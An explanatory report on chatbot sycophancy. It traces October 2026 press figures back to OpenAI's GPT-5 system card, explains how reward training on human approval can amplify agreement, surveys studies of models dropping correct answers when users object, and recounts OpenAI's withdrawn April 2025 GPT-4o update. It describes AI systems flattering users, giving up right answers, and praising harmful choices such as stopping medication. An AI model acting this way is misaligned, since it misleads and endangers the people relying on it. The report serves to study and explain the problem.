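# How OpenAI trains ChatGPT to push back on users and reduce sycophancy

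## What was reported in October 2026 and where its figures come from

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. People use it to look things up, write and program, and many also discuss their plans, quarrels and worries with it. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce fitting replies. Such chatbots tend to side with the user. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreement, praise or validation based on what the user wants to hear rather than on the merits of the case.

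Suppose a user writes that their savings fell by 50% last year and rose by 50% this year, so they are back where they started and were smart not to sell. A sycophantic reply would congratulate them on breaking even and keeping a cool head. But a 50% fall takes $10,000 to $5,000, and a 50% rise brings that to only $7,500. The user is still down 25% and would have needed a 100% rise to break even. A useful reply would explain this, and it can add that holding on may still have been sensible, since selling at the bottom would have locked in the 50% loss.

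Both replies can be equally polite, but the first agrees with the user regardless of the arithmetic. If the savings had doubled in the second year, the user would have been right and the chatbot should have agreed. Counting how often a chatbot agrees therefore doesn't measure sycophancy, because someone has to judge whether the user was right.

That judgment is harder when there is no sum to check. If a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, a chatbot may warmly approve, knowing only the user's side. Researchers call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive validation of a person's conduct, feelings or self-image, often where no single answer is correct. Pushback is a reply that corrects, questions or disagrees with the user. A chatbot overcorrects when it quibbles, lectures or turns cold for no good reason.

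In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the withdrawn version as sycophantic and "overly flattering or agreeable". Users had complained that it was a yes-man and offered no intelligent criticism, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

### The October reports

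On October 11, 2026, the Hungarian journalist Ferenc Zalaba wrote in PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era ends") that OpenAI was putting growing weight on ChatGPT's ability to contradict people when they are wrong. According to the article, the chatbot should point out mistakes, question unfounded claims and present several points of view. It should also stay helpful and empathetic, because less flattery need not mean a chatbot that is cold or hostile, or that lectures users on their stupidity.

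The article also gave figures that Zalaba attributed to OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of flattering replies had dropped from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying subscribers. Zalaba gave no date for any of these figures, and the headline was that ChatGPT would "soon" stop being a *bólogató János* ("nodding John", Hungarian for a yes-man), so a reader could easily have thought the figures were new that week.

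Three days later, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), in English "Artificial intelligence is starting to argue with people", repeated the claims and all the numbers in Ukrainian. It added that the change matters most to people who want personal advice, help with a conflict or emotional support. Some of the meaning was lost. The summary under the headline put excessive agreement at less than 6% without mentioning a test or an older model. The text also described replies as approving where Zalaba had called them flattering. An approving reply can be deserved, as it would be for the user whose savings really had recovered.

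These outlets are not independent of one another. InternetUA credited PCWPlus.hu in its text and linked to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, at the end. PCWPlus.hu listed one source, an article titled "ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end" on the technology site Digital Trends. Neither the Hungarian nor the Ukrainian article quotes anyone at OpenAI or links to an OpenAI document. It is unclear what prompted the Digital Trends article.

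### The source of the numbers

All the figures in the October articles match a short passage on sycophancy in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety report that OpenAI issues with a model, and the company published this one when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025.

| What was compared | October 2026 articles | OpenAI, August 7, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in OpenAI's test | 14.5% | 0.145 |
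| GPT-5 in the same test | under 6% | 0.052 (gpt-5-main), 0.040 (gpt-5-thinking) |
| Change among free users | down 69% | down 69% (gpt-5-main) |
| Change among paying users | down 75% | down 75% (gpt-5-main) |

The second row has two scores because GPT-5 was a group of models. The faster model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, while gpt-5-thinking worked through harder ones at length before replying. Software called a router chose between them. OpenAI presented gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, so the like-for-like comparison is between GPT-4o's 0.145 and gpt-5-main's 0.052, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Both GPT-5 scores fit the phrase "under 6%".

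The first two rows come from an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of prompts outside the live product. OpenAI chose messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response, so the 14.5% figure does not estimate how often GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary use. It also does not describe the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, because the baseline was the most recent GPT-4o. The other two rows are production measurements, which estimate how often a behavior occurs in real ChatGPT traffic. They come from early A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. OpenAI called these measurements preliminary.

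Zalaba's closing remarks also closely resemble what OpenAI wrote in August 2025. Zalaba said that OpenAI's work was unfinished and that the company was studying emotional dependence and mental distress with the help of experts. Under the heading "Looking ahead," OpenAI had written that it was researching emotional dependency and distress, and was asking clinicians and specialists in human-computer interaction to comment on its definitions and tests. Fourteen months later, the Hungarian article still described this work in the present tense. Whatever prompted the Digital Trends piece, much of what reached Hungarian and Ukrainian readers was OpenAI's account of GPT-5 from the summer of 2025.

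### Scores that train the model

During GPT-5's training, OpenAI also scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use and used the scores as a reward signal. A reward signal is a number assigned to each answer, and training adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes it in a post on sycophancy. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them using reward signals. It then updates the model to produce more answers like the higher-rated ones and fewer like the lower-rated ones. OpenAI uses several signals at once, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its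 models should behave.

A grader is a person or model that scores answers, either for training or for a test. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports using language models as graders in its tests for forbidden content and factual errors, but it does not specify who or what graded answers for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI published in October 2026

In the week of the Hungarian article, coverage of OpenAI's ChatGPT news focused on more visual answers rather than pushback. The company briefed journalists on October 7 about bringing GPT-6 to the chatbot. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, described answers with graphics, charts, forms and buttons. One demonstration broke a seven-speed bicycle down into its parts, and another produced a roast lamb recipe that recalculated the ingredients for a different number of guests. On October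 8, Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, also presented more visual answers as the main feature.

A new measurement of sycophancy would more naturally appear among OpenAI's safety publications. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists nine items from October 7 to November 9, 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity, protections for teenagers and covert influence operations. None has sycophancy in its title, but two could still be relevant. OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on October 29, too late to have prompted the articles. Its October 7 safety update for two of the GPT-6 models came out early enough, but the title doesn't show whether the update includes a newer sycophancy score, and neither PCWPlus.hu nor InternetUA mentions one. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* also lists no titles about sycophancy among the product announcements from October 21 to November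 10.

The percentages in the October articles come from OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the articles contain no new measurements. By the time the articles appeared, OpenAI was already moving ChatGPT users to GPT-6.

### The models and their dates

OpenAI's model names are confusing because Sol changed rank between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a balanced model for everyday work; and Luna, the fast, cheap one. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave July 9 as the date of general release. The GPT-6 flagship was a new model, Astra, and Hall (2026) covered its September 3 launch in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Franzen (2026) explained in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* that Sol had moved to the middle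 of the range. A comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol is therefore between an old flagship and a newer mid-priced model.

Most people also sometimes get a model later than its release date. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that GPT-6 Sol and Luna were at first available to subscribers in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. GPT-6 began to reach every tier of ChatGPT, including the free one, about two weeks later.

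| Model | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Release |
| GPT-4o | Late April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an overly flattering update |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Release, with the sycophancy scores that the press repeated in October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | June 26, 2026 | Limited preview; general release set for July 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Launch of the new flagship |
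| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22, 2026 | Release, at first for ChatGPT Work and Codex |
| GPT-6 in ChatGPT | October 7–8, 2026 | Rollout to all tiers begins |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | Release |

Only a test of GPT-6 itself can show how sycophantic it is. GPT-5's score can't be assumed to be an upper limit, because a newer model can improve on one behavior and get worse on another. The GPT-5 system card reports that, on OpenAI's tests for forbidden content, gpt-5-main did better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit advice but significantly worse on threatening hate speech.

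## How training on human approval teaches a chatbot to agree

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it knowledge and fluent prose, but not the habit of answering questions. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a three-step method for adding that habit.

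OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then trained the model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

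The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. So human approval is a useful guide to a good answer. But the reward model learns to favor whatever the contractors chose, including agreement with the user if they tended to prefer it.

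### From choices to scores

People can say which of two answers they prefer, but training needs a number for each answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way to get one. It links the chance that a person picks answer a over answer b to the gap between their rewards, r_a and r_b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and when the gap is 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its rewards best fit the choices people made.

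The chatbot's training then aims for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it learned from. Without it, the chatbot could also end up giving the same high-scoring answer over and over. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β means a weak one. The best possible result has an exact form:

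new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

### How a small preference grows

The user in the earlier example thinks that a 50% loss and a 50% gain cancel out. Suppose the chatbot congratulates such users 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time, and that raters who compare the two replies choose the congratulation 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

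With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the congratulation by exp(4.05), or about 57.7. This raises its weight from 0.2 to 11.5, while the correction's weight stays at 0.8, so the congratulation's share rises from 20% to 11.5/12.3, or 93.5%. With β = 0.2, the factor is only 7.6 and the share rises to 65.5%. The table gives the results for other levels of preference.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Chatbot agrees, β = 0.2 | Chatbot agrees, β = 0.1 |
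|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 56% | 45.5% | 73.6% |
| 60% | 65.5% | 93.5% |

Four in ten raters wanted the correction, yet with β = 0.1 it almost disappears. Training favors the answer with the higher score rather than reproducing the split in the votes, so a small but steady lead is enough. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior opinion and the reward as the evidence. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 3 to 2 count ten times over, as if ten independent witnesses had each favored agreement by that margin. A leaning that raters share doesn't cancel out over thousands of comparisons the way their careless mistakes tend to.

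Real training stops short of the ideal result, and answers differ in many ways besides agreement. A reward for being correct could easily outweigh a gap of 0.405. In the same example, raters with a slight preference for correction would make agreement very rare.

### Anthropic's tests in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of whether raters lean toward agreement. It came mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tested five assistants that have since been replaced: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2.

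The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a math solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also backed down easily. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. In the last test, the researchers credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poets in 300 prompts. The assistants could name the right poet when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake.

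To test whether human choices might be responsible for sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Other things equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

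A six-point increase would turn an even split into 56%. In the table above, that is enough to raise agreement from 20% to 74% when the penalty is weak.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who believed them. The agreeing replies were very persuasive, because each was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored them above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of the apparent preference for flattery therefore probably comes from raters not knowing the right answer.

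The effect of the training was mixed. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and picked the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chatbot repeated fewer of the user's errors. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback and repeated more of the user's errors. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human approval could explain only part of its sycophancy.

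### When training must amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when the ideal version of this training makes a chatbot agree more with false beliefs. It happens when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward and a smaller β means heavier training. Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have a higher average reward.

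Training is also most likely to teach agreement on errors that the starting model sometimes corrects and sometimes accepts. If the model almost always corrects a particular error, it produces hardly any agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

The researchers then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from larger sets made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but these reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts.

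Reward models differ greatly in how often a user's wrong suggestion changes which answer they favor. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. When a model had otherwise favored the right answer, adding the user's suggestion made it favor the wrong one 11.7% to 86.9% of the time.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that in the second case, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT users judge replies to their own prompts when they give a thumbs-up.

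### Agreement that was there before

Approval training can amplify agreement, but it may not be the main source. To find out, several groups in 2026 compared copies of the same model saved at different stages of training. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish such copies, so these studies used open models, most of them small.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests on three models. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training, which uses comparisons between answers.

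| Test | Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
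| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Social sycophancy had already risen by 27 to 35 points by the end of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text matters more than people's preferences. They acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning text was written by larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. The small models may therefore have learned approval-seeking indirectly, from that text.

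Preference training can also have a larger effect than in these results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested OLMo 3, using multiple-choice questions and 11 different objections. The model gave up a correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it, even though the training data contained no obvious examples of a chatbot giving in.

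The cause was where the answers came from. In almost half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model in the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels to favor the tiny model's answers cut that to 0.6%. No person had expressed a preference for agreement. The training magnified differences between the two models, including one that never showed in the text.

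This also helps explain why some rows in the table show increases and others show decreases. Tülu 3's developers drew the answers for preference training from a pool of models, and the training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in. When Blank and colleagues used answers from the Qwen pair instead, its rate of giving in more than doubled.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest survey of this kind, covers 741 saved copies from 30 lines of models. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral dilemma and a verdict it had supposedly already reached, then had the user object. In most lines, the models were already giving in before fine-tuning, and later training typically changed the rate by about 11 percentage points, in either direction. In OLMo 3, the sharpest rise came late in pretraining, when the developers added text containing instructions.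 Before the rise, an opposing opinion increased the chance of a reversal by 24 points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps, that difference grew to 59 points. But later training largely determined which dilemmas a model gave in on, so two models with the same average can give in on different dilemmas.

### Imitation, obedience and missing knowledge

A chatbot might also agree because it learned from human writing, in which people tend to go along with whatever someone has just claimed, because it treats the user's opinion as an instruction, or because the user's claim is the best evidence it has about the answer. These causes are hard to tell apart from the replies alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three suspected types of sycophancy in 948 situations. A program given only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time, although the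 types were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. Researchers have learned more by changing the situation and observing how the chatbot responds.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, placed a claim in front of multiple-choice questions. Just mentioning that B was one of the options made the models more likely to choose B, and had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Pretrained models, which learn by imitating text, ranked sources in much the same order as their fully trained versions, so deference to a claim in the prompt doesn't require training on human approval.

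But when the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped them more often. Tülu 3 dropped its answers most often right after fine-tuning, and OLMo 2 did so more often after each stage. The other studies gave pretrained models high sycophancy scores, but they used objections that came with arguments, or first answers that the model hadn't produced itself.

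Yao and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favored the right answer before anyone made a claim. A claim in the prompt mostly changed answers that the model only weakly favored, as one would expect if the claim filled a gap in its knowledge. But when a user objected and named another option, OLMo 2 gave up even the answers it favored most strongly every time, which missing knowledge can't explain.

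Instruction following is too narrow an explanation for why models give in to misleading cues. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of cue on five families of models. Only one kind, a suggested answer, resembles an instruction. The others included irrelevant facts and faked earlier replies, and OLMo 2 stuck to a faked reply about 99% of the time. In four of the five families, for every 100 questions on which the trained model changed a right answer, the pretrained model did so on fewer than four. The count includes only questions that a model got right without the cue, so a weaker pretrained model would have had fewer right answers to change.

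**The claim as evidence.** *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the most recent models in this research, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions they could answer correctly. A false claim swayed the models far more when it seemed to come from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Whether the user or only a fact-checking grader would see the reply made little difference.

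A chatbot seeking approval in the moment should have behaved differently without an audience. But approval training could still be a cause, because it could leave behind a habit that persists when nobody is watching. Unsupported claims also had more influence when they came from the user than from a neutral third party, so something about the user still matters. The study concerns facts, and the researchers found no consistent sign that flattery or social sycophancy works the same way.

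If sycophancy is partly ordinary openness to new information, reducing it also makes models less willing to accept correct information. In a further test, half the questions were ones the models had got wrong, paired with a claim that pointed to the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a reliable source, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 was harder to persuade in general, which helps explain why it agreed with users much less often. The researchers found the same link inside two smaller models. When they switched off 1,000 of the billions of internal connections, chosen only for their role in sycophantic replies, the models also became less likely to accept valid corrections.

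## The GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Developers rarely say which change in training made a commercial chatbot more agreeable. OpenAI did in spring 2025, because it had to explain a GPT-4o update that it had withdrawn within days. It published a short explanation at the end of April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

### From release to rollback

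GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The company expected the change to seem subtle. In a three-sentence entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI mentioned memory, better problem-solving in science and math, and a more proactive manner.

*Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, by Gerken for the BBC, describes two replies that users shared online. One user wrote on Reddit that they had told ChatGPT they had decided to stop taking their medication, and that it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on this case. Another user shared a screenshot in which ChatGPT praised them for being angry at someone who had asked for directions. *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, by the programmer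 Simon Willison, quotes a reply to a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the title of the user's post, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

People share replies like these because they are shocking or funny, so these examples can't show how common such answers were. But OpenAI itself wrote in its May account that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

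Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A user extracted the old and new versions from ChatGPT, and Willison compared them. OpenAI had previously told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. In the new prompt, it told the model to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

OpenAI later said that the line about the vibe had not caused the sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had encouraged that explanation in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), in which he blamed a system message with unintended effects. The new prompt was a weak stopgap because a model that has learned to flatter during training keeps that tendency in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point at the time, according to The Decoder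 (2025).

On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, from late March, which took about 24 hours to complete. The March version also had problems. SiliconANGLE noted that Reddit users had been complaining of a "praise bias" since the start of the year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep the March update's improvements in math, science and coding. Their New York Times article, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also describes people who suffered serious harm while using GPT-4o that spring and summer, both before and after the rollback.

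### How the rewards tipped toward flattery

At first, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In May, it said it had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

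One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favor agreeable replies, and they rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Someone told that their business plan is genius may well click thumbs-up, even if the business later fails. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

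A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The main signal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, so the totals are:

frank answer = 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.7 + 0.9w

The two are equal when 0.3 = 0.7w, which makes w about 0.43.

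| Weight of user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

The frank answer scores higher below 0.43, and the flattering one does above it. The answers themselves haven't changed, and the frank one still leads by the same margin on the main signal. As in the savings example, even a small difference in score can change a model's behavior.

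In the same example, two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. If approval has a weight of 0.3, which is below the limit, the frank answer wins by 1.06 to 0.97. If approval is left out and another change cuts the main signal's weight from 1 to 0.6, the frank answer still wins, by 0.60 to 0.42. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.66. OpenAI tested many adjustments separately before combining them, and those separate tests would not have revealed a problem of this kind.

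These scores and weights are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. Its explanation agrees with what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that teams examining the update found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is less clear whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes was new. In its first post, OpenAI presents the votes as a normal part of teaching its models, but in its second it describes the reward signal based on them as an addition. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the votes this way for the first time, after collecting them for years.

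ChatGPT's memory feature lets it draw on earlier conversations with the same user. This could plausibly worsen flattery by giving the chatbot more of the user's hopes and opinions to agree with. OpenAI said it had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company gave no figures or examples.

### Why the tests let it through

OpenAI's pre-release checks included offline evaluations of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results for this update generally looked good. The company later concluded that these evaluations were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy. The evaluations had also helped OpenAI choose the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety.

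The safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. They also covered some high-stakes subjects, including suicide and health. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, such as encouraging a bad plan from a user with no malicious intent. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

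Sycophancy was a known problem before the update. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI had no release test to check whether a new version followed the rule.

OpenAI tested the remaining candidates in small live trials, comparing users' votes, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI had also trained the model partly to win user approval. A trial that mainly measures approval can't show whether a model is more helpful or more flattering, and too much flattery may even improve the result.

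The remaining check was hand testing by experienced model designers, who look for problems that don't show up in the metrics. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some of the testers said the new version felt slightly off.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specific concerns. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If it did, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about the problem that users found within hours.

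OpenAI released the update because of its good test results, despite the unease of its own experts. It later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to change its training, its tests and how it tells users about updates. There is public evidence of several of these changes.

| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
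| Train against sycophancy | OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5, released in August 2025 |
| Improve offline evaluations and live trials | The GPT-5 system card has sycophancy results from both |
| Test for problems beyond sycophancy | In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its safety review before release now covered mental health and emotional reliance |
| Offer a choice of personalities | By late 2025, users could pick styles such as "candid" or "quirky", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report |
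| Seek broader, democratic feedback on default behavior | OpenAI used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec |
| Check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec | The release notes list four revisions of the document from September 2025 to August 2026, but no scores for how well models follow it |
| Let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase | The release notes up to August 2026 mention no such phase |
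| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes by July 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) |
| Give hands-on testers more say | OpenAI makes these decisions internally, and outsiders can't check them |

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It made a good start in June 2025 by listing faults in a new version of ChatGPT's voice mode, including occasional sounds resembling ads or background music. The same month, it told users it was withdrawing a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

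Later entries in the release notes are less thorough. The entry for the March 16, 2026, update to GPT-5.3 Instant is a single sentence about a better follow-up tone and fewer teasing phrases, and it lists no limitations. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers and, by mistake, also reduced it for a setting meant for longer thought. The notes did not mention either change until February 4, when the company corrected the mistake.

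OpenAI's most important promise was to treat a model's behavior as a possible reason to stop a launch, even when live trials looked good and the evidence of a problem was indirect or a matter of judgment. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because a launch that never happened usually leaves no public record.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies about self-harm over a long conversation. The previous default model complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.7% of replies and the new GPT-5.6 Sol in 90.1%, so the violation rate roughly tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would investigate why the results differed.

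As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a reassuring live trial more weight than a warning from another source. But this time it checked the live trial for bad replies and also relied on a deliberately difficult test, whose scores don't represent ordinary use. The decision therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, though it does show that a clearly worse score doesn't always stop a launch. The system card has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell how the model scored on it or whether any score would have held the model back.

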